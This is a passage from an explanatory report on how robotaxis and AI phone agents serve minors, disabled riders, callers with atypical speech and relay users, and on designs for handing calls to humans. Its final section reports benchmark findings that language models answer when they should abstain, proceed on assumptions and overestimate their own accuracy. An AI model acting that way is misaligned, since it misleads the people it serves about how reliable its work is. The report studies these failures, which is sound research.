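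In 2016 Uber and Lyft both told California's regulator that a driver who thought a passenger looked too young could ask her age and cancel the trip. Uber also wanted to be lenient with a driver who arrived late at night in a rough area, found a child alone, and reasonably decided to take her home and report it afterwards.

A robotaxi also takes the child home, but nobody has decided that this is the safest thing to do. Waymo requires account holders to confirm that they are adults, and it may suspend parents who book rides for their children. It told the regulator that reliably checking every rider's age is not feasible. Interior cameras help its staff spot underage riders, but the San Francisco Chronicle found that parents thought they were unlikely to get caught.

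In most of the failures in earlier sections, people entitled to a service could not get it. Here the service carries a minor it is not supposed to serve and treats her as an adult. Many parents think she is safer on an ordinary day than with a stranger at the wheel, and they may be right. But her age matters when something goes wrong. During the December power cut, one 14-year-old could not book a Waymo home from a San Francisco shopping centre. Her mother was at an event without a car, and the girl spent an hour and a half on public transport.

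Stricter checks also have drawbacks. Uber argued in 2016 that asking passengers for identification would shut out adults who have none, and software that estimated ages from faces would sometimes reject adults who look young. In Phoenix, Waymo instead offers accounts for riders aged 14 to 17, each linked to a parent, who can follow the trip. The company then knows from the family that the passenger is a teenager. Waymo wants permission to do the same in California, where the regulator already lets Uber and Lyft carry teenagers under certain conditions. The union wants the ban to stay. Linked accounts would give many families a reason to stop hiding their children's ages, but the accounts would not cover 13-year-olds like Rivera's daughter.

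### Who gains and who loses

Removing the driver helps passengers whose main obstacle was the driver, including guide dog users, people who fear being alone in a car with a stranger, and teenagers whom drivers would turn away. It harms passengers who relied on the driver for physical help, such as a wheelchair user who cannot lift her chair, or to notice a problem they could not report, such as a passenger who has lost consciousness.

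Many people belong to both groups. A blind man may be glad that no driver can refuse his guide dog and still want an arm to hold between the car and the clinic door. The head of a seniors' foundation in San Diego has praised Waymo for helping older people do more, which it probably does for those who can reach the kerb by themselves.

A single figure for "disabled riders" can therefore rise while some of them lose the service altogether. Suppose that guide dog users request 900 rides a month in a city and wheelchair users request 100:

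| | With human drivers | With driverless cars only |
|---|---|---|
| Guide dog users' rides completed | 675 of 900 | 882 of 900 |
| Wheelchair users' rides completed | 60 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| All rides completed | 73.5% | 88.2% |

These numbers are invented, but the real ones could mislead in the same way. After a few months the wheelchair users would probably stop asking, and the overall figure would rise to 98 per cent.

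A city can avoid this by keeping human-driven accessible vehicles alongside the driverless cars, as Waymo does through its partners, but someone has to keep paying for the drivers. Washington's accessible rides come almost entirely from taxi companies, which already struggle to find drivers and need ordinary fares. If robotaxis take many of those fares, the city could lose accessible taxis even though no wheelchair user has been able to switch to a robotaxi.

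## Phone agents and callers with atypical speech or a relay operator

When Social Security's phone bot could not understand a man with a speech disability, his benefits specialist knew the call had failed but not which part of the software had caused the failure. A phone agent has to detect speech, decide when the caller has finished, transcribe the words, work out what the caller wants, and reply, and each step can fail for a different kind of caller.

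In a *cascade* system, separate programs transcribe the caller's speech, choose a response and speak it. Newer *speech-to-speech* models take in audio and produce audio without transcribing it first. Many still rely on a separate detector to identify when the caller starts and stops speaking.

### Detecting speech and waiting for it to end

A voice activity detector estimates how likely incoming sound is to be speech and ignores anything that scores below a threshold. *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial voice agents with synthetic callers. At the default threshold of 0.5, one synthetic voice got no response in any of its 27 sessions. In 67 of 128 simulated calls, the agent greeted the caller and then fell silent. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 largely fixed the problem.

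None of those voices represented a disability. Bhosale and colleagues suspect that some were too quiet. If so, callers with weak voices, including many people with Parkinson's disease, could fail in the same way. To the operator, it might look as if the caller had said nothing.

A lower threshold lets in more noise, though. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) tested voice agents on simulated customer calls and found that agents mistook a background broadcast for the caller. Some answered it, and others stopped mid-reply.

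Once the agent has detected speech, it must determine when to answer. The simplest method is a timer that treats a certain length of silence as the end of the caller's turn. *People Making Conversation* (2026) reports a default of 500 milliseconds for both OpenAI's and Google's real-time voice services. Such a timer cannot distinguish a hesitation from a finished turn, as *Less can be More* (2026) points out.

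An agent that replies after half a second of silence would often interrupt even fluent speakers. In the Turkish speech that *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) analysed, the median pause within a turn lasted 0.50 seconds, so the agent would interrupt at about half of such pauses. A caller who reads out a nine-digit number in three groups pauses twice. If the agent had a 50 per cent chance of interrupting at each pause, it would interrupt 75 per cent of these callers. To interrupt at no more than 10 per cent of pauses, it would have to wait 1.38 seconds after every turn.

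Phone agents need to wait longer for people who speak slowly, and for people who stutter and have a *block*, in which the voice stops completely partway through a sentence or word. If the agent responds too soon, it receives half an account number, tells the caller that the number is invalid, and talks over the other half. *Cripping AI* (2026) reports that speech software often cuts off people who stutter. *Everything Counts* (2025) describes a similar problem in research on people with dementia, where the voice assistant starts talking when they pause briefly in mid-sentence.

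Newer detectors also use the caller's words. "My number is four one" is obviously unfinished, however long the silence after it. In *TurnBench* (2026), detectors that used only sound answered too early more often than those that also used language. But in the Turkish study, a language model trained for the task shortened the wait by only about a tenth of a second at the same rate of interruption. Using words also requires a good transcript, so it probably helps least when the software cannot make out what the caller is saying.

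### Turning speech into words

Researchers usually measure transcription by its *word error rate*:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

The best test of commercial services on slurred speech is *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025). Dysarthria is slurred or imprecise speech caused by impaired control of the speech muscles. In September 2025, Alsayegh and Masood ran 732 recordings of eight people with cerebral palsy or motor neurone disease (ALS) through eight services. The best service got about one word in a hundred wrong for mildly affected speakers, but more than half of the words wrong for severely affected speakers.

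The study had no control group and instead cites error rates below 5 per cent for typical speech in other tests. Its recordings came from a head-mounted microphone, which gives clearer sound than a phone line. It also left out utterances shorter than three words, so the results do not cover the "yes" or "no" that a phone agent often asks for.

Automatic recognition of atypical speech has improved a great deal. Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026), in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, compared 25 systems on 11,218 recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy or Down syndrome. The best had an error rate of 13.4 per cent, compared with 39.3 per cent for Wav2Vec2, an older system. Errors still rose sharply with the severity of the speech impairment.

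Moure and colleagues then trained one model further on recordings of dysarthric speakers and tested it on different ones. Its error rate fell from 13.9 to 6.6 per cent. Telling untrained models the speaker's diagnosis did not help. These results suggest that much of the problem comes from a shortage of suitable training recordings, which a vendor could address. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on similar recordings in which the best team reached an error rate of 8.11 per cent. However, a company that buys an ordinary phone agent may not get a system with this special training.

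*What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) tested 11 freely available speech recognition models on 3,430 clips of stuttered speech from interviews. When the goal was the sentence the speaker meant, without the repetitions, the best model had an error rate of 13.9 per cent. Whisper large-v3, a widely used OpenAI model, had a rate of 16.1 per cent, and the others ranged from 24 to 73 per cent. The best model transcribed "I had therapy", spoken with repetitions and a block, as "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat". The study did not include fluent speakers for comparison.

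| Speakers | Best error rate without special training | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly slurred (2 people) | 0.9% | Under 5% for typical speech in other tests | Alsayegh and Masood |
| Moderately slurred (2 people) | 17.7% | Same | Alsayegh and Masood |
| Severely slurred (4 people) | 51.8% | Same | Alsayegh and Masood |
| Slurred, all severities (437 people) | 13.4% | 39.3% for an older system on the same recordings | Moure and colleagues |
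| Stuttering (3,430 clips) | 13.9% | None | Toyin and colleagues |

Progress on accents is less steady. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent that had the most errors. Averaged over the systems, the gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese English. It shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets. The gap is smaller for most other accents, but people with the accents that produce the most errors also use the phone.

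A newer model can be much worse for one group of speakers. On one set of recordings, Meta's 2023 model MMS had an error rate 65 points higher than an earlier system's for speakers whose first language was Nkore, a Ugandan language. Anyone who upgraded after checking only the average score might not notice the difference.

Tests closer to real phone service also find large differences between models. In *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026), the gap between the best and worst accent exceeded 10 points for several models, and Singaporean, Chinese, Scottish and Indian English were among the hardest. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), which tested British accents on financial voice assistants, found gaps below 2 points for some models. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the largest gap, 9.4 points, because it did badly on Scottish speech when it processed the audio in chunks. The same model had the lowest error rate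 on slurred speech in Moure and colleagues' comparison. A good result for one group of callers is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will serve another, and the model's setup may matter too.

### From words to a finished task

A language model can often repair a poor transcript from context, for example by working out that "chains my address" should be "change my address". It cannot work out a surname or an account number this way, and one wrong digit is enough to stop the agent finding the account. If each word had an independent 13.4 per cent chance of being wrong, only 27 per cent of nine-digit numbers would be transcribed correctly. The real figure is probably higher, because digits are easier to recognise than open conversation and errors tend to cluster.

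*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in full phone agents. Cascade systems that correctly transcribed fewer than 70 per cent of names, codes and similar details completed 37 per cent of tasks, compared with 60 per cent for the rest. Asking the caller to spell a name is the usual remedy, but many cascade systems failed to respond to spelled letters or short answers. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) found that failed identity checks were the most common obstacle in the failures it examined. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out.

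Both studies also measured what accents do to the whole call, using synthetic voices. Ray and colleagues ran 114 retail tasks, such as returning an item, first with American accents and then with a variety of others:

| Provider | American accents | Varied accents |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 45% of tasks completed | 44% |
| OpenAI | 71% | 60% |
| xAI | 48% | 30% |

Bogavelli and colleagues gave 12 systems the same 90 scenarios with and without a French accent. The accent cut task completion by an average of 10 points in cascade systems, and by 17 in the worst, but caused no significant loss of accuracy in any of the three speech-to-speech models.

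Speech-to-speech models have not clearly solved the problem. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-1.5 was in both studies, and it lost 11 points in the one with varied accents. Ray and colleagues changed the caller's persona along with the accent, which may explain some of the loss. Another likely reason is that the model handles a French accent better than some of the others.

Even a successful call can require more effort from a caller with atypical speech. In *τ-Elicitation* (2026), simulated callers who mispronounced words succeeded about as often as other callers, but the agent asked them to spell things more often and their calls lasted 26 seconds longer. For someone who stutters, spelling out a name may be the hardest part of the call, and an organization that tracks only completed tasks would miss this extra effort.

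Badly timed replies cause further trouble. In realistic conditions, with noise, accents and interruptions, xAI's agent interrupted callers 84 times per hundred turns, and Google's left nearly a third of turns unanswered. OpenAI's rarely interrupted, but it reacted to almost every cough or stray remark as if the caller had addressed it. A caller who makes involuntary sounds could keep stopping such an agent mid-sentence.

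Agents also struggle with real speech. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested them on recordings of people who hesitated and corrected themselves. The best system completed 60 per cent of tasks and interrupted least, but its interruption rate was still 13.5 per cent. Agents tested in September 2026 for *VAmoS Part Deux* completed between 17 and 45 per cent of simulated calls. The tasks in the two tests differ too much to show whether agents are improving.

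No published study appears to have tested a complete phone agent with callers who stutter or have slurred speech. The speech recognition studies used real speakers but gave them no task to complete, while the studies of whole calls used synthetic voices or speakers with ordinary hesitations. None of these studies measured how well a human clerk would do. A clerk who doesn't know the caller would also find severely slurred speech hard to follow, but can at least notice that the caller is still trying to speak.

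### How a relay call works

Some deaf and speech-disabled people avoid these problems by making a *relay call*, in which an operator or interpreter speaks their words for them. The National Association of the Deaf, a US advocacy organisation, describes the two main kinds. In video relay, the caller signs to an interpreter over a video link, and the interpreter speaks to the business by phone. In text relay, the caller types, and the operator reads the words aloud and types the answers back.

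For the person who picks up, the call goes roughly like this, according to SMCCCD's *Best Practices for Answering Calls from a Relay Service*, a help page for staff at a Californian community college district:

1. An unfamiliar voice says something like "Hello. This is the relay service", and usually asks whether the person has taken a relay call before.
2. The operator speaks the caller's words. The person answering should talk to the caller, not to the operator.
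3. After each reply there is a pause while the operator types or signs it and the caller responds.
4. In some calls, "go ahead" marks the end of a turn.

Federal rules require text relay operators to type at least 60 words a minute. An agent speaking at 150 words a minute finishes a 30-word reply in 12 seconds, but an operator typing at the minimum speed takes 30 seconds to relay it. The line would be silent for 18 seconds before the caller finished reading, and the caller would then have to type an answer. Video relay is faster because the interpreter does not have to type.

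Operators must normally relay everything word for word, so they cannot cut a long menu down to the option the caller needs. Regulators evidently expected that some users would need more than one call to get through recorded or interactive messages, because the rules forbid relay providers from charging for the extra calls.

### Why a relay call looks suspicious

The long pauses in a relay call make it resemble a line with no one on it. The opening resembles a sales call because a stranger announces the name of a service, and the number displayed may not be the caller's. The identity check can resemble fraud because someone who is plainly not the account holder gives the account holder's name and date of birth after a delay, as if looking them up.

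Human staff make these mistakes too. The National Association of the Deaf's *Message to Businesses* cites a growing number of reports that businesses refuse relay calls. It quotes a 1997 observation by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, that people hung up on the calls because they thought they were sales calls or "third-party" calls. Some banks refused relay calls, citing confidentiality, although operators are not allowed to disclose what they hear.

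The suspicion of fraud has some basis. In 2004 and 2007 the FCC warned businesses that people were posing as deaf callers to buy goods with stolen cards. The association replies that fraudsters also use ordinary phone calls, and that businesses should apply the same security checks to both. US rules require businesses to answer relay calls the same way they answer other calls.

An AI receptionist or call screener may reject relay calls, though this is an inference from how these systems work. An agent that ends a call after ten seconds of silence would cut off the text caller in the example above. If it first asked "Are you still there?", the operator would have to type that too, adding to the delay. Software that identifies customers by voice would receive a different operator's voice on most calls.

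Agents are also poor at following a conversation with more than two people. *MP-Bench* (2026) tested voice agents in group conversations. In a turn-based game where nobody addressed them explicitly, nearly all of them did no better than chance at judging when to speak, though several did well when the cues were explicit. A text model given a transcript labelled by speaker was almost perfect in both settings, so the problem is solvable. Without such labels, an agent might treat the relay operator's "one moment, please" as the caller's answer.

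Gallaudet University's undated slide *A New IVR Issue* describes older automated phone systems that make the person receiving a call press a key to accept it. A deaf person does not hear the instruction, so the call never connects, and the system has no place to record that staff should call through a relay service. This is a bigger problem for services that depend on callbacks, as Social Security's 800 number did in fiscal 2025.

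Relay calls should in some ways be easier for a phone agent than for a receptionist. Relay operators have to speak clearly, so transcription should rarely be the problem. An organisation can tell an agent once what a relay announcement means and have it wait longer on every such call, but it has to train each new receptionist. Whether the agent can recognise the announcement and hand over a call that is going wrong depends on its design.

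### Text channels and software that speaks for the caller

Callers who can type may not need the phone. Of the 278 tasks in *τ-Voice*, GPT-5 completed 85 per cent by text, while the voice agents completed between 26 and 38 per cent in realistic conditions. Some of that gap comes from GPT-5's ability to reason at length before it answers, but GPT-4.1, which does not reason this way, still completed 54 per cent by text. A company could help a person who stutters more by offering the same service by text than by spending years improving its speech recognition.

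Many deaf Americans have American Sign Language as their first language, and for some of them a chat window in English is another barrier. Direct video calls to staff who sign avoid both typing and an interpreter. CSD's *Direct Video Calling (DVC)*, a presentation by a company that provides such calls, reports that calls to the Social Security Administration averaged 27.6 minutes by video relay and 20.75 minutes with a signing agent. The company has an interest in these figures, and the two groups may have called about different things, but the time saved is plausible because no interpreter has to relay what each person says.

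AI software can also do what a text relay operator does, reading the caller's typed words aloud and transcribing the reply, without another person listening. *Seeing the Voice, Preserving the Self* (2026) cites a 2024 announcement by Nagish, which offers AI communication tools, that the FCC had certified it to provide relay services. For people who already talk through a speech device, *It's Complicated* (2026) suggests that AI could prepare likely phrases so that they can answer before the other person moves on.

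Other systems repair the caller's own speech. *STEAMROLLER* (2026) describes software that repairs the text of stuttered speech and was tested on recordings in English and Mandarin. The system in *Re-Sonance* (2026) converts slurred Mandarin into synthetic speech, with worse results for severely affected speakers. It also uses a language model to fill in words it could not recognize. Human relay operators are not allowed to intentionally alter what a caller says. There is good reason to hold software to the same rule, because a wrong guess in a clear voice is harder for the listener to notice than a mumbled word.

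An AI assistant could even make the whole call. The voice-agent tests give a rough idea of how that might go when a company's agent answers, because their callers are AI systems with synthetic voices. Callers with a clear American voice completed 71 per cent of retail tasks with OpenAI's agent, compared with 60 per cent for callers with varied accents. A deaf or speech-disabled user could benefit a good deal, provided the company's identity check accepts an assistant and its speech detector picks up the assistant's voice.

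## How an agent can recognise a user it was not built for and hand over

An agent that cannot serve a caller can still make a *handover*, transferring her to a person who can, along with the information it already has about her case. The agent must first recognise that she needs one. She may say so, her answer to a question the service asks everyone may reveal it, the conversation may show signs of trouble, or a statistical detector may flag her input as unfamiliar.

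### The caller says so

A caller who says "I need a person" or "I stutter, please wait" knows her situation better than any detector, and she decides how much to reveal. In a Gartner survey, 87 per cent of customers thought a company that uses AI must let them speak to a human, and 44 per cent of respondents to an Alchemer survey said AI had made this harder. Neely (2026), in *Where a no gets decided (Customer service)*, takes both figures from an advocacy group and advises treating them as campaign material.

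Not every caller who needs a person can or will ask for one. Some can't ask aloud because the software cannot transcribe their speech, some don't know that a person is available, and others would rather not tell a company about a disability. The agent may also miss a less direct request for help. *Mm, Wat?* (2025) reports that conversational agents can ask users to repeat themselves but struggle to recognise when a user has not understood the agent. A hard-of-hearing caller who keeps saying "sorry?" may therefore get the next question instead of a slower repetition.

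*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service design in which even a clear request for a person does not by itself trigger a transfer. The software counts handover requests and clarifications, and applies fixed rules to determine whether a transfer is appropriate. This prevents one stray word from ending a call that the agent could have finished, but it may force a caller to repeat a request she struggled to make the first time.

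Companies have a motive for such hurdles. Contact centres track *containment*, which *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) defines as the share of calls that the automated system resolves without handing off to a human. Every handover lowers it. If the system also counts abandoned calls as resolved, containment rises when unusual callers give up.

### The service asks everyone

A service can ask every caller at the start whether they want to talk, press keys or continue by text. Nobody has to disclose a disability, because a caller who stutters can choose text just as someone on a noisy train might. If the service stores the answer, it doesn't have to ask again on the next call.

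If the question takes five seconds, asking it on 10,000 calls takes up about 14 hours of callers' time in total. Callers may also choose badly, because a person with a strong accent cannot know in advance whether the software will understand her. Stored answers go out of date when someone recovers from surgery, and they may apply to the wrong person when a family shares a phone.

A stored preference can also reveal a user's disability to people who then refuse to serve them. When Valerie Hyatt told two Uber drivers in advance about her guide dog, both cancelled. A service can reduce this risk by storing what the agent should do, such as "wait two seconds before replying", without the reason. Giving untrained speech models the speaker's diagnosis did not improve their transcription of slurred speech, so the service would lose little by leaving it out.

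### The agent notices trouble

An agent can also watch for repeated misunderstandings, long silences and a lack of progress on the task. Users don't have to disclose anything for this to work, and it can identify people who did not expect to have difficulty.

However, the signs tend to come late. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate how relevant each turn of a failed conversation was to its failure. In customer-support chats, the models rated fewer than 5 per cent of turns as highly relevant, and the first of these came, on average, 73 per cent of the way through. In appointment-booking calls, it came 84 per cent of the way through.

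The figure for the booking calls depends partly on how the dataset defines failure. *Detect, Explain, Escalate* (2025) reports that the dataset contains 13,524 real phone dialogues and counts a call as a breakdown if the user hung up or asked for a person late in the call. About a third of the calls meet that definition, which excludes callers who gave up in the first few seconds.

Baidya and colleagues also built a monitor that learns from the outcomes of past conversations and lets the operator choose between earlier alerts and more accurate ones. Its best accuracy in the support chats was 81 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for a simpler predictor. An operator who wants alerts early enough to be useful has to accept an accuracy below 81 per cent.

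A randomised experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, suggests why late alerts matter. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 customer service workers in August 2024. The company randomly chose 302 of them to supervise an AI agent that handled some of the more standard text chats. A monitoring program transferred a chat to the worker when the problem was beyond the agent or when the customer seemed frustrated. Workers could also step in on their own judgement. The researchers compared 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar chats that other workers had handled from start to finish:

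| How the chat reached a worker | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Customer came back within a week | Rating out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program found the problem too hard | 44% | 19% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Program detected frustration | 9% | 41% longer | 6 points more often | 0.93 lower |
| Worker stepped in | 12% | 10% longer | 3 points less often (could be chance) | 0.52 lower |
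| It never did | 35% | 65% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

Frustration usually triggered a transfer late in the chat. Workers who took over at that point replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues suspect the workers thought it was too late to save these chats. When workers chose to step in, they did so earlier and put in about as much effort as on technical problems.

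The lottery decided which workers supervised the agent, but not which customers became frustrated. Although Wang and colleagues matched chats on twelve characteristics, some angry customers may still have had worse problems to begin with. The agent was also a 2024 system. But the results are a good reason not to use anger as the main trigger for a handover, especially since a caller who quietly gives up may never show any.

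Other signs are ambiguous too. Ten seconds of silence could mean that a caller is stuck, a relay operator is typing, or someone has gone to find her bank card.

### A detector flags unfamiliar input

In *selective prediction*, a model answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains. Raising the threshold usually reduces wrong answers but leaves more cases unanswered. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces the study of this trade-off to a 1970 paper by Chow. A phone agent could use selective prediction by transferring a caller to a person whenever its confidence about what she wants is low.

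Low confidence has many causes, though. Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, studied a smartwatch voice assistant whose users were mostly between 60 and 90 years old. It gave a generic reply when it was unsure what the user wanted, which happened with 6 to 7 per cent of requests. The researchers sorted 3,030 different utterances that had triggered this reply:

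- About 71 per cent were not requests at all. The watch had picked up a television or a conversation with someone else.
- About 24 per cent were clear requests for something the watch could do.
- About 3 per cent were clear requests for something it could not do.
- About 2 per cent were too vague or asked for several things at once.

Handing all of these to a person would have wasted a great deal of time on noise from televisions. Schneider and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to separate requests from noise, so that the watch could ignore the noise. The classifier with the best overall score would have ignored about one in ten genuine requests, which is a lot for a watch that also places emergency calls.

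The dataset also did not include requests that the watch had misread with high confidence. Confident misreading, which Alkhatib and Bernstein warned about, is the most serious weakness of this route. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (Huo, Zhang and Tang, 2025) tested OpenAI's Whisper in heavy background noise. Between 10 and 20 per cent of the word fragments Whisper produced were wrong despite confidence scores above 0.7. The researchers' correction cut the mismatch between confidence and accuracy by 58 per cent. They tested noise rather than speech impairments, but a confident error would be just as hard to detect in either case.

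Confident errors may also be more common for the people a model serves worst. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested selective prediction on five sets of photographs, X-rays and text. In one text task, the model answered only the half of the cases it was surest about. Accuracy rose from 77 to 95 per cent for one group, but only from 65 to 75 per cent for the worst-served group. In a task with photographs of faces, accuracy for the worst-served group fell, because the model was wrong about that group more often when it was confident than when it was unsure. Abstaining helped every group once the researchers trained the models to be about equally accurate for all of them, but that training requires knowing who belongs to which group.

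Because a model is trained on few examples of people in small groups, it may be less confident about them and abstain more often, as *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out. If those people then wait longer for a clerk, the company is running a two-track service, which *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues can amount to differential treatment when uncertainty correlates with a protected characteristic such as race or disability. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that an institution could do this deliberately, citing "uncertainty" to deter people it does not want to serve.

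Abstention rates can be similar across groups of users. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined a system that predicts pupils' answers and abstains on 20 per cent of them. The rate was between 19 and 22 per cent for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender. But it rose from 15–18 per cent in the younger year groups to 22–29 per cent in the older ones, probably because older pupils get harder questions.

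Flagging people by how they speak also raises a privacy problem. If a detector is good at picking out the speech of people with Parkinson's disease, its flag is in effect a guess at a diagnosis, which some callers may not have told anyone about or may not know they have. The agent can use the flag to offer another way of communicating, then delete it.

### When is a handover worth the cost?

Suppose the agent will fail a caller with probability *p*, a failure costs *C*, and a person's time costs *L*. If the agent carries on, the expected cost is *p* × *C*. If it hands over, the cost is *L*. It should therefore hand over when:

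*p* × *C* > *L*, or equivalently *p* > *L* / *C*

If handing a call to a person costs $8 and a failed call costs $80, the agent should hand over once the chance of failure exceeds 10 per cent. If failure means the user loses $8,000 in benefits, the threshold falls to 0.1 per cent, so in practice the agent should send almost everyone to a person.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the same rule in terms of the chance of success and prove that a biased estimate of that chance raises the expected cost. In the $80 example, an agent that overestimates its chance of success by 15 percentage points would hand over only when the true risk of failure reached 25 per cent.

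The simple rule assumes that the person always succeeds. Selective prediction makes no assumption about who, if anyone, deals with the cases a model declines, as *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) explains. In *learning to defer*, the model also learns how well the human expert does on different cases, and passes on those where the expert has enough of an advantage. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) dates the first such framework to 2018. If the person fails with probability *q*, the rule becomes:

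(*p* − *q*) × *C* > *L*

For a caller with severely slurred speech, the agent might fail 60 per cent of the time, and a clerk who has never met her might fail 50 per cent of the time. At $80 per failure, transferring her to the clerk avoids an average of $8 in failure costs, exactly what the clerk costs. Offering her a text chat might help her far more than transferring the call.

An agent also has to decide when to hand over, since waiting gives it more evidence but uses up the caller's patience. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) treats this as an optimal stopping problem, in which the agent chooses at each step whether to continue or escalate. It concludes that improving the agent's estimate of its chances of success matters more than refining the decision rule. The evidence comes from simulations and from coding models, which get quicker feedback on their mistakes than a phone agent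 does.

The rule's biggest practical weakness is that the company pays for the clerk (*C*), while the caller bears most of the loss from a failed call (*L*). If a caller who silently gives up costs the company only $2, the company will never find an $8 handover worthwhile, even when the agent is certain to fail. The rule protects users only if someone makes the company count callers' losses in *L*.

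### A worked example with 10,000 calls

Suppose that 2 per cent of 10,000 callers are users the agent was not built for, and that a detector finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the assumed interface | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Everyone else | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags, or about 27 per cent, are right. The detector is fairly good, but the people it is meant to detect are so rare that false alarms outnumber correct flags.

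Handing over all 670 calls can still make sense. If the agent fails every caller outside the assumed interface and no others, and a person always succeeds, the agent has a 27 per cent chance of failing a flagged caller. That is well above the 10 per cent threshold for handing over when a failure costs $80. The chance for an unflagged caller is about 0.2 per cent, so the agent should carry on with those calls.

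The agent should not tell callers that they seem to have a speech impairment, because nearly three in four flags are wrong. It can instead say that there is a problem with the line and ask how they would like to continue.

The service could also offer every caller a choice at the start. Suppose that when the choice is a person, 80 per cent of callers outside the assumed interface take it, along with 10 per cent of everyone else. When the choice is text, suppose it works for 60 per cent of callers outside the assumed interface, and 10 per cent of everyone else choose it too. With a person costing $8, a failure costing $80 and text costing practically nothing, the results would be:

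| Design | Calls a person takes | Of these, needless | Unusual callers missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent only | 0 | 0 | 200 | $16,000 |
| Detector only | 670 | 490 | 20 | $6,960 |
| Everyone offered a person, no detector | 1,140 | 980 | 40 | $12,320 |
| Everyone offered a person, plus detector | 1,617 | 1,421 | 4 | $13,256 |
| Everyone offered text, plus detector | 513 | 441 | 8 | $4,744 |

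Offering every caller a person while keeping the detector misses the fewest callers, but it costs nearly twice as much as using the detector alone. It becomes the cheaper option once a failure costs more than about $474, and losing a month's benefits could easily cost more than that. "Needless" is also a harsh word for handovers that callers chose and were glad to get.

Offering text is less wasteful because a caller who switches to it for no special reason takes up nobody's time. It also leaves fewer people for the detector to find.

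These results depend on invented rates, and the last two rows assume that the detector and the offer miss different people. A spoken offer that needs a spoken answer would often fail the same callers the detector misses, so the agent should accept a key press too. The 90 per cent is also an average, so a detector could reach it by finding all 180 callers with slurred speech and missing all 20 relay calls.

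### Do language models ask for help when they should?

Unlike a simple confidence threshold, a language model can reason about whether it has understood a caller. In experiments in 2025 and 2026, however, models were often poor at acting on their doubts.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions they should not have answered outright, such as those with unknown answers or missing information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training in reasoning made models 24 per cent worse at it on average, and a carefully written instruction helped but did not solve the problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution, but answer anyway. Training may be able to fix this. A September 2026 paper gives its main finding in its title, *Rewarding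 Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*.

For agents that carry out tasks, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or muddled three to five necessary details in each. The agents could ask a simulated colleague, who replied only to questions about one of those details. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts:

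| Model | Database tasks, all details given | Database tasks, had to ask | Programming tasks, all details given | Programming tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

The models were better at asking than their scores suggest, because an agent had to uncover every missing detail to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 61 per cent of them in the database tasks. If it had a 61 per cent chance of finding each of four details independently, it would find all four only 14 per cent of the time. But no model found even 40 per cent of the missing details in the programming tasks. The GPT models seldom asked and went ahead on assumptions, while Gemini asked many irrelevant questions about the databases. When Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller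 model to ask better questions, it solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju directly tested when models escalate decisions. They gave eight models cases from real records, such as loan applications, and told them how accurate a simple prediction rule was for cases of that kind. Each model predicted the outcome, then chose whether to act on its prediction or pass the case to a human. GPT-5-mini mostly acted when the stated accuracy was above about 53 per cent, while GPT-5-nano's threshold was about 91 per cent. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. The models also overestimated their own accuracy in two-thirds of the comparisons.

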